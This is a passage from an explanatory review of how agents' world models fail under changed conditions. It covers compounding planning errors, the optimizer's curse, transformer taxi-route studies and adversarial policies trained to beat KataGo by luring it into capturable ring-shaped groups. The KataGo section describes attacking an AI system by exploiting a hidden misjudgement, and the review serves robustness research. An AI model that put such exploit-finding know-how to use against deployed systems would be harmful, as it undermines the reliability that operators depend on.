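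The theorem also doesn't imply anything about how likely the harmful change is. In the betting game, the agent that has cause and effect reversed does as well as the best policy until a coin sets X in more than 37.5% of rounds. Lucas's critics have made a similar point about economic policy. Several studies had found that the US central bank changed how it set interest rates over the decades, yet simple models that were fitted to past data and ignored people's expectations seemed to stay accurate. To explain this, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people do look ahead, and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had really changed. He then fitted a simple model to the simulated data, and its equations shifted so little that tests would usually have found the model stable. The model was wrong about causes,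 as Lucas had argued, but the real policy changes were too small, and their effect on behaviour too weak, for this to matter much.

That result is somewhat reassuring if an agent will meet only changes like those of the past, but less so if it is put to a new use, which may involve much larger changes. Because training tends to remove errors that lower an agent's score, the wrong models that remain after training are likely to fail only under changes that training left out.

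Regret also differs from harm. The mistaken agent misses a chance to win when a coin sets Y and loses a point per round when a coin sets X, but both count as regret. A medical system that wrongly admitted every asthmatic would incur regret, as would one that wrongly sent them home, though wrongly admitting them would probably do much less damage. It could still do some, because hospitals are dangerous places, particularly for people with weak immune systems, as Caruana and colleagues point out. A disaster also requires that one of the actions the agent wrongly prefers be destructive, so the theorem can't show that a wrong model will ever lead to one.

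A correct causal model doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent must also know what has changed. Suppose an agent correctly believes that Y causes X, but nobody tells it that a coin flip now sets X. It sees an ordinary-looking X, bets as usual and loses a point per round on average, as the agent with the wrong model does, but its error is about its present situation. Richens and Everitt note that adapting to a known change is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent needs at least as much knowledge to adapt to an unknown change, including any knowledge it would need if the change were known. An agent facing unknown changes therefore needs both the causal model and a way to notice the change.

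Finally, the theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment. It would apply to a system that only predicts deaths in a hospital that has changed its admission policy, but not to the use that worried the pneumonia researchers, in which the system's advice would have changed the patients' care. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proof.

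### Agents that change their environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem about agents whose actions do have effects, although the changes it considers are changes of goal. The environment has a finite number of states, each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent receives goals made up of several steps, such as "go to the workshop, then fetch an engineer". It is competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate relative to the best policy.

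They show that anyone can extract a world model from such an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to aim for one of two results in 50 pushes, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times, and to show by its first move which one it has picked. A competent robot picks the likelier result. By repeating the question with other numbers in place of 30, we can narrow down the door's true probability. If P is that probability, the estimate is wrong by at most

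√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If a door opens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 51 steps must have that probability right to within about 0.11. If the agent is equally reliable on goals of up to 201 steps, the error can be at most about 0.05. So an agent whose choices imply a larger error must exceed the 10% failure rate on some goal within the same step limit.

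The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If pushing the door causes an accident one time in a thousand, the same formula with 51 steps allows an error of about 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability. An agent could treat the accident as impossible and still be within the limit. Richens and colleagues note that agents with imperfect reliability or limited goals need not learn about such unlikely events. This weakens the theorem where safety matters most, since many serious accidents are rare and overlooking the risk of one would barely affect an agent's success rate.

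Agents that pursue only one-step goals need no world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts perfectly on all such goals whatever the environment's probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They also tested how much the theorem depends on competence at every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, all their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. But the extracted world models still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

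An agent that can pursue many goals may still fail to cope with a changed environment. Suppose X and Y are two features of the same state, and X influences Y within a single step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action, but those probabilities almost never settle whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent that has the direction of cause backwards could therefore pass every test of its ability to pursue new goals, and still go wrong once something outside the agent sets X or Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Success on a wide range of tasks in one environment is thus limited evidence about how an agent will do in another.

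### Agents that are right only in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent meets the 2025 theorem's standard of competence. They prove that if an agent that reacts only to its current state and goal is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, some long enough goal will make it fail more often than that, because small shortfalls build up over many steps. The 2025 theorem remains true, because it requires competence only up to a fixed number of steps. But it becomes very precise only for agents that are reliable over very long goals, and imperfect agents eventually become unreliable as goals get longer.

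Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's world model one transition at a time, where a transition is a single step from one state to another after a given action. They build goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone, and see whether the agent's choices fit the transition's true probability. When they do, the limit on the agent's error is tighter than under the 2025 formula. In one comparison using goals of up to 100 steps, it was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. The tester must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records, so the method can't reveal errors about things that nobody has measured.

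To illustrate this, they built a maze with 625 states and an agent that had learned about it from a limited number of random walks. They put a key and a door at places where the agent's world model had passed the check, and a pen and a sheet of paper at places where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

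The contrast is partly built into the experiment, because the agent planned its routes with the same world model that the researchers had checked. Still, the maze clearly shows that an agent can perform well while being badly wrong about parts of its environment, as long as its tasks don't take it there. It also shows that a change can expose an error by making the agent's plans pass through the transition it is wrong about. The failure in the maze was harmless, since the agent only wasted time.

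When an agent does fail, its behaviour may not show whether a wrong model is to blame. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct an imaginary environment in which the same behaviour would have been nearly optimal. An observer might conclude that the agent believed it was in that environment, when it actually had an accurate model and planned badly. To tell a false belief from bad planning, the observer needs other evidence, such as the network's internal activations.

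## How does planning enlarge a small error?

A planning agent uses its world model to predict the results of many possible plans, then follows the one with the best predicted result. This can enlarge a small error in two ways. Errors accumulate, because each predicted step starts from the predicted result of the previous one. The choice is also biased toward plans the model overrates, because an overestimate can make a plan rank first.

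### How errors accumulate

Suppose a world model has a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error is just under 10% in a plan of 10 steps and about 63% in a plan of 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100).

How much one error matters depends on what follows it. For example, suppose a pump earns 1 point for every minute it runs and has a 1% chance each minute of breaking down for good. If the agent's world model leaves out breakdowns, it predicts 100 points over 100 minutes, while the true average is 63.4. If the pump instead restarted a minute after each breakdown, the same error would make the prediction only about 1 point too high.

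Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a general limit on such gaps, now known as the simulation lemma. It compares the value of one policy in the real environment with its value in the model. In the form that researchers now use, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two numbers limit the model's error in every state:

- ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward.
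- ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state, in the L1 norm. To compute this norm, one takes the difference between the true and the predicted probability of each possible next state, ignores the signs and adds the differences up.

If V(s) is the policy's true value from state s and V̂(s) is its value in the model, then

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. The lemma multiplies errors about rewards by this horizon. It multiplies errors about what happens next by roughly half the horizon squared, because a wrong next state can make the predictions for every later step wrong, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

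Kearns and Singh's original version limits the error in each probability separately. It guarantees an accurate value if every probability is right to within an amount proportional to (ε/(N × T × G))², where ε is the acceptable error in the value, N is the number of states, T is the number of steps and G is the largest possible return. If the number of steps doubles, the guarantee therefore requires probabilities at least four times as accurate.

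Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual form overstates the danger for long plans, because it lets the same probability go astray again at every step. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. In the pump example ε_T is 0.02, since the model is off by 0.01 for "running" and by 0.01 for "broken", so the overlap after 100 steps can fall to the same 37% as before. For a plan of H steps without discounting and with correct rewards, the two limits are

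usual limit: ε_T × H(H − 1)/4

tight limit: H − (2/ε_T) × [1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H]

| Steps in the plan | Most points available | Usual limit on the error | Tight limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The error from the unbreakable-pump model exactly reaches the tight limit. Lengthening the plan from 10 to 100 steps makes the largest possible error about 80 times larger. For 1,000 steps, the usual limit is useless because it allows an error five times the total points available.

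These limits apply to the error in estimating a given policy's value. An agent that picks the policy that looks best under a wrong model may overrate that policy and underrate the one it should have picked, so Lobel and Parr put its possible regret at up to twice the limit.

The lemma also assumes that the model's error stays below ε_T in every state, including states that training never covered. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the states a policy visits inside the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version, which adds a penalty that depends on how far the policy departs from the one that collected the training data. So a developer who measures a 1% error on the training data has a guarantee only for plans that resemble that data.

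### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An agent's own mistakes can carry it out of its training domain. The clearest example is imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and need not plan. A car might learn to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it encounters a view that isn't in the recordings, so its next action may well be wrong too.

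Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast this can grow. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then over T steps its extra cost is at most

T² × ε

where each step costs at most 1. With an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 100 steps can therefore include up to 10 costly steps on average. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the average would be 0.1. The limit is tight, meaning that some tasks really are this unforgiving.

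In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the learner's error rate is low in the situations it brings about itself and an expert who took over after a mistake could recover from it. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert then takes over, the limit becomes u × T × ε. With u = 2, the car's limit falls from 10 costly steps to 0.2. On a mountain road where one swerve sends the car over the edge, u can be as large as T, which makes the limit quadratic again.

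To meet the condition on the error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts for itself, while the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action. The learner retrains with these examples added to its data, and the cycle repeats. In effect, DAgger extends the training domain to include the results of the learner's mistakes. In their tests, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

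Later work found that copying recordings can be safer than the quadratic limit suggests, even without such help. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. They proved that a learner's regret, the reward it loses relative to the expert, grows only in proportion to the task's length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. When they trained a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on runs of different lengths, scaling the rewards to keep the total comparable, regret did not rise with length.

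Ross and Bagnell take the learner's error rate as given. Foster and colleagues ask how much error remains after training on a given number of complete recordings, and they bound the behaviour over a whole run at once. The two results are therefore compatible. Quadratic growth can return if the learner needs separate parameters for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case a learner that can question the expert does no better than one that only copies recordings.

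Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down by itself after a disturbance. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the imperfect learner, which reacts badly to the results of its own errors. Training on expert recordings that cover a wide range of situations avoids the problem.

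### Why the best-looking plan is often overrated

Accumulated errors can make a plan look better or worse than it is, but choosing the plan with the highest estimate adds a bias toward overestimation. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, quoted on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With 100 equally good options, it is about 2.5 standard deviations too high.

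If all the options are equally good, the agent may get less than it expected, but it loses nothing by its choice. It can lose when some options are worse and their estimates are less certain. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar plan is worth exactly 10 points. It can also consider unfamiliar plans that are each worth 8, but its estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three unfamiliar plans, at least one looks better than the familiar plan about 7% of the time. With 99, at least one does about 90% of the time, and the agent then gets 8 points instead of 10. Searching through more plans makes the agent do worse on average, even though its model is no less accurate.

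Some sets of errors don't have this effect. A model that overrates all plans by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Smith and Winkler also found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, which remained true after they corrected their figures in 2007. When one plan is clearly better than the others, the agent usually chooses it despite the errors.

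In reinforcement learning from fixed data, an agent learns only from recordings and can't try anything for itself. This closely resembles the choice between familiar and unfamiliar plans, because the recordings show what some actions lead to and the agent has to guess about the rest. Among many unseen actions, the one whose value the agent overestimates most can look best. Many methods then use the highest estimate in one state to compute the value of the states that lead to it, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states and accumulates. An agent that learns by acting would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent with only fixed data can't correct itself this way.

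Using *stable-worldmodel*, a platform for testing world models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found a likely case of planning enlarging a small error. They trained an agent called TD-MPC2 on recordings of an expert pushing a T-shaped block to a target. It succeeded in 12% of trials, while an agent that only imitated the same recordings succeeded in 75%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the figures were 4% and 84%. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2 chose unfamiliar actions whose results its model mispredicted. A plot of its internal states shows them drifting quickly away from those in the recordings. When TD-MPC2 could collect its own data, it did about as well as a standard method, or better, on most of a set of simulated control tasks. But those tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on fixed data.

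### When a longer search finds worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a planner's choices got worse as it searched. They used publicly released world models that predict the results of actions in a compressed description of camera images. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this 30 times. In one task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The researchers carried out the planner's current best plan after every round to see whether it worked.

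The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model predicted increasingly good results. With 60 rounds, it was 28%. The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point in its 30 rounds, because the search had replaced good plans with worse ones that the model rated more highly.

Tian and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved twice as far per action as in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, but its score on held-out data looked normal. The failing plans used actions that were too large, which the model wrongly predicted would end at the goal. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded in 82% of problems and the share of lost solutions fell from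 52% to 5%.

The tasks and the environment had not changed, so the planner alone had made the hidden error matter. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the general point that the optimiser concentrates on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are. MuZero's search depended on its policy to keep it away from actions that its model predicted badly.

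A planner doesn't always find such errors. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the solutions they had found during planning, but the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost solutions from 52% to 37% on the Wall task. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the failing plans there combined actions within that range into sequences that the model mispredicted.

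Selection and accumulation can also reinforce each other. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that propose action sequences unlike anything in the training data. The model's first prediction errors may be small, but they grow as it bases later predictions on earlier mistaken ones.

### Planning in changed environments

Maes and colleagues also tested how planners perform when the situations or their appearance change. They used the block-pushing task with three world models, LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM, all trained on the same expert recordings. In the easiest test, they took the start and the goal from expert play. They then took both from recordings of random actions, which leave the agent and the block in positions an expert would rarely produce. Finally, they kept the random recordings and changed one visible feature at a time.

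| Test | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and goals from expert play | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Starts and goals from random play | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random play, new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random play, new block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random play, new agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Random play, new agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Changing the background colour does not affect how the block moves, but it cut LeWM's success rate from about half to 6%. LeWM succeeded more often with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones, perhaps because the target in the training images was green. A comparison with the first row overstates the effect of appearance, because the move to random play had already lowered LeWM's success by 43 points and DINO-WM's by 72. Not every change in appearance lowered success, since PLDM did as well with a new agent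 shape as without one.

These failures are evidence that modest shifts can ruin a planner's performance, but they don't show which mechanism caused them. A model that misreads the picture starts its plan from a false belief about where things are, and would fail even if it then predicted the effects of its actions perfectly.

### Prediction error as a warning

Maes and colleagues tested whether a planner's prediction error could show when its plans were about to fail. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings: expert recordings from the training set, expert recordings held back from training, random play, and random play with every visible feature changed. They then compared the average prediction error in successful and failed trials. The errors rose as the settings moved further from training, but within each setting the errors in successful and failed trials largely overlapped. This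 held for both models they examined, LeWM and PLDM.

An invented example shows how such an overlap can weaken an alarm. Suppose half of 100 plans fail, and the prediction error exceeds the alarm's threshold in 60% of the failures and 50% of the successes. The alarm goes off for 30 plans that fail and 25 that succeed, and it misses 20 failures. A plan that triggers it has about a 55% chance of failing, compared with 50% for all plans. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

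The overlap may arise partly because the average counts every part of a prediction, while success depends on only a few. A model can be wrong about much of the scene without harming the plan, for the same reason that value-equivalent models can be wrong about most of their environment. But an error at the moment when the agent touches the block can ruin the plan, even if almost all of the prediction is right. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, mainly cause the failures. The overlap alone doesn't establish that, since an error measure weighted towards what matters for the task might have separated the two groups better.

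Measuring a prediction error requires the real outcome, which is available only after the agent has acted. Before acting, the agent has only the model's own predictions, which the planner has already selected because they look good. Tian and colleagues tested whether scores based on those predictions could distinguish failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The predicted distance from the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task, and no other score based on the predictions alone exceeded 0.63.

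Prediction error rises on average as conditions move away from training, so a developer who monitors many runs can still use it to detect that something has changed, though not to identify which plan will fail. A planner can also check whether its predictions match its intended actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small separate network to infer, from the predicted states alone, the total movement that must have produced them. When the planner lowered the scores of plans whose actions didn't match that movement, its success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, without any correction to the faulty model.

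### When planning limits the harm

Short plans with frequent checks prevent much of the accumulation. Suppose someone inspects the pump every 10 minutes and can restart it at once if it has broken down. The average loss is then 0.44 points per 10 minutes, or about 4.4 points over 100 minutes instead of 36.6. The world model still leaves out the possibility of a breakdown, but each inspection corrects any false belief about whether the pump is running.

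Replanning had a similar effect in Tian and colleagues' experiments. On Wall, the planner's success rose from 39% with a single plan to 88% when it could observe the result and plan again. Part of that gain came from stopping each search after 10 rounds, before the plans got worse. The first shorter search succeeded in 54% of problems, so a second plan accounts for the rest of the gain. In the other two tasks, replanning raised success from 64% to 70% and from 77% to 85%. The block-pushing agents in Maes and colleagues' tests had little chance to benefit from replanning because they carried out 25 steps before looking again and had only 50 steps in all. Agents that replan more often might cope better with the same changes.

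An agent that plans only a short way ahead can overlook delayed harm. If it plans 10 minutes at a time, for example, it has no reason to oil a pump that would otherwise seize up in an hour. Developers can also make a planner rely less on its predictions about unfamiliar actions, which is called pessimistic planning.

Reacting to every new observation can make an error worse if the agent reacts badly. This feedback makes errors grow exponentially in imitation learning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends having the learner commit to several actions at a time as one way to reduce it. This suits systems that settle down on their own, where leaving a small error alone does less harm than a bad correction.

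New observations help only if the agent can still repair the damage. An agent that wrongly believes it can restore any deleted file may check the disk after every command and see at once that a file is gone. If there is no backup, it still cannot recover the file.

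## What brings hidden errors to light in skilled agents?

An agent can do its job almost perfectly and still have errors in its beliefs that nobody notices until conditions change. The change may happen by chance, as when a closed road forces a driver off the usual route, or an opponent may choose it because the agent handles it badly. Researchers have studied chance changes with taxi routes and deliberate ones with the board game Go, and a chess experiment compares the two directly.

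### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the taxi network that seemed to have an incoherent street map. The researchers started with public records of taxi rides and a street plan of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other, but no map. A transformer learned to predict the next direction in the list.

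They trained separate networks on three kinds of route: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, as traffic might cause, and random walks that eventually reached the destination. On new pairs of origin and destination, all three networks produced legal routes 96 to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

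Two common tests also made the networks look good. Their preferred next turn was legal almost every time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues argue that the first test is too easy and illustrate this with a simple game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random can't make an illegal move until a column fills up, and it moves legally in more than 99% of positions.

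They therefore tested whether a network could tell places apart over several moves. They counted a network as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. In the first test, two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, so the network should have accepted the same continuations after both. The shortest-path network scored 10% and the random-walk network 50%. In the second test, two routes led to different places, so the network should have accepted some continuations after one route and rejected them after the other. The shortest-path network identified 20% of these continuations, and the random-walk network identified practically all of them.

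Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 pairs of places and added a false street only when a route would not fit without one. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with physically impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether isolated mistakes could explain this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

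Finally, they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination in time. Some detours used a random legal turn, and others used the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows the share of rides that the networks still completed legally.

| Training routes and type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
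|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random turn | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, least likely turn | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random turn | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, least likely turn | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A rough calculation, which assumes rides of about 30 turns, suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path network fail. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 74% of such rides would have no detour, and with a 10% chance, 4% would have none. These figures are close to the network's success rates. The streets hadn't changed, but in training every partial route had been the start of a shortest path to the destination, and after a detour that was usually no longer true.

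The random-walk network also had about 40 times as much training data and 17 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the kind of route seems to matter most. The network trained on shortest paths with altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and had about a third as much data, yet it completed only 52% of rides with 1% random detours.

### A good map and a lost taxi

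Vafa and colleagues blamed the networks' fragility on incoherent world models. But Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in the random-walk network and traced its failures to errors about the taxi's position.

They first checked that the network uses the map by editing its activations during a ride so that the encoded position moved to a different intersection, one move from the destination. If the network relies on that position, its next turn should be right for the new position. In 200 test cases, the turn was right 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the position of a random intersection and 0% with no edit.

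The network represents each intersection by a pattern of activity. Each layer has 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation lies in about 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. The overlap does no harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. When that signal weakens, noise can make another intersection's pattern the most active, and the network then acts as if the taxi were there.

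Most of these errors are harmless because the intersections the network confuses usually allow the same turns. The network also works out its position partly from the positions it recorded over the last several moves, which can correct an error. On long test rides, the network misidentified its intersection at 1.5% of steps and recovered within five moves in about two-thirds of cases.

The protection fails when the position signal weakens further, because the network can then mistake its location for a less similar intersection. When the network recovered from a slip, the mistaken intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the true one. In a quarter of the cases that ended in an illegal turn, the two intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves. In another 29%, the signal had almost disappeared and the two typically had no legal moves in common. Most of the remaining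 illegal turns happened either when the network had identified the right intersection but traces of others still influenced its choice, or when a signal to give up and stop had become active.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test rides behind the strange map, where they produced 57% of the illegal turns. An illegal turn was therefore about 24 times as likely in those positions as elsewhere. If the risk in each kind of position stayed the same, their greater frequency in the test rides would by itself roughly double the overall rate of illegal turns. This also weakens the earlier comparison with randomly changed routes, which spread the errors evenly over each ride.

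Detours cause the same problem gradually. A single forced turn disturbed the position signal no more than a turn the network chose itself. But forcing the least likely turn nearly always sends the taxi away from its destination, so repeated detours leave it far from there late in the ride.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by repairing the signal. In the slips where the mistaken intersection still resembled the true one, clearing the noise removed 80% of the probability that the network gave to illegal turns. Where the signal had almost disappeared, restoring it removed 75%. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides completed despite 75% least-likely detours rose from 63% to 72%. Vafa and colleagues had measured 51% for such detours, so the improvement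 matters more here than the level. The repair helps diagnose the errors but is not a remedy, because it uses the taxi's true position, which the network is supposed to work out for itself.

The test of whether two routes lead to the same place had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the network had correctly located both taxis at the shared intersection. It went wrong later, during the long continuations the test requires. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 98% to 17%.

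They traced failures in detail only for the random-walk network, but the original verdict is better supported for the shortest-path networks, which they also measured. In the network trained on true shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network, and could read the exact set of legal turns for 18%, compared with 99%. A probe trained to locate the taxi succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 54% for their standard method, so the network does hold information about position. But editing that information changed the network's turns far less reliably. The network did have a usable representation of the destination's direction.

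The two networks failed the same kind of test for different reasons. The shortest-path network seems never to have learned most of the street plan in a form it could use, and it didn't need to on undisturbed rides. The random-walk network learned the plan but forms false beliefs about its position in conditions its training hardly covered. More practice on long, distant rides might well help the second network. A smaller network trained on the same random walks six times instead of once lost track of its position about a third as often.

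### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how play might continue. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

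Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

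A new adversary, trained against the patched program, found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the group but does not defend it in time. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary at that setting. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

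Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because of one specific misjudgement KataGo makes. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The method worked even when the expert gave KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

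More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Unlike planners that search with a faulty model of what their actions do, KataGo searches using the real rules of Go, so it correctly predicts how each move changes the board. Its error is in judging the resulting positions, and searching further helps only if the search reaches the point where the danger becomes obvious.

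Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25. At layer 26 they differed sharply, but only in a few channels, the separate grids of numbers that make up a layer. A later version of KataGo, retrained to resist the attack, differed from the original in much the same channels. This suggests where the network goes wrong about rings but doesn't establish it, because the researchers only compared activations. They didn't edit them, as the taxi study did, to see whether KataGo's judgement changed.

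KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local rule to assess whether a group is safe, and that this rule works for ordinary groups but fails on larger ones. If so, the rule is a belief that is accurate only within the training domain, and self-play was unlikely to expose the error because KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself with the same flaw.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings to start a small fraction of its practice games, initially 0.08%. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 at only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

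In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the developer's own retraining of KataGo, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table also includes a result with more search from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work.

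| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a ring-building adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained by the developer | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, retrained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
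| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show that none of the defences removed the weakness. The vision transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause.

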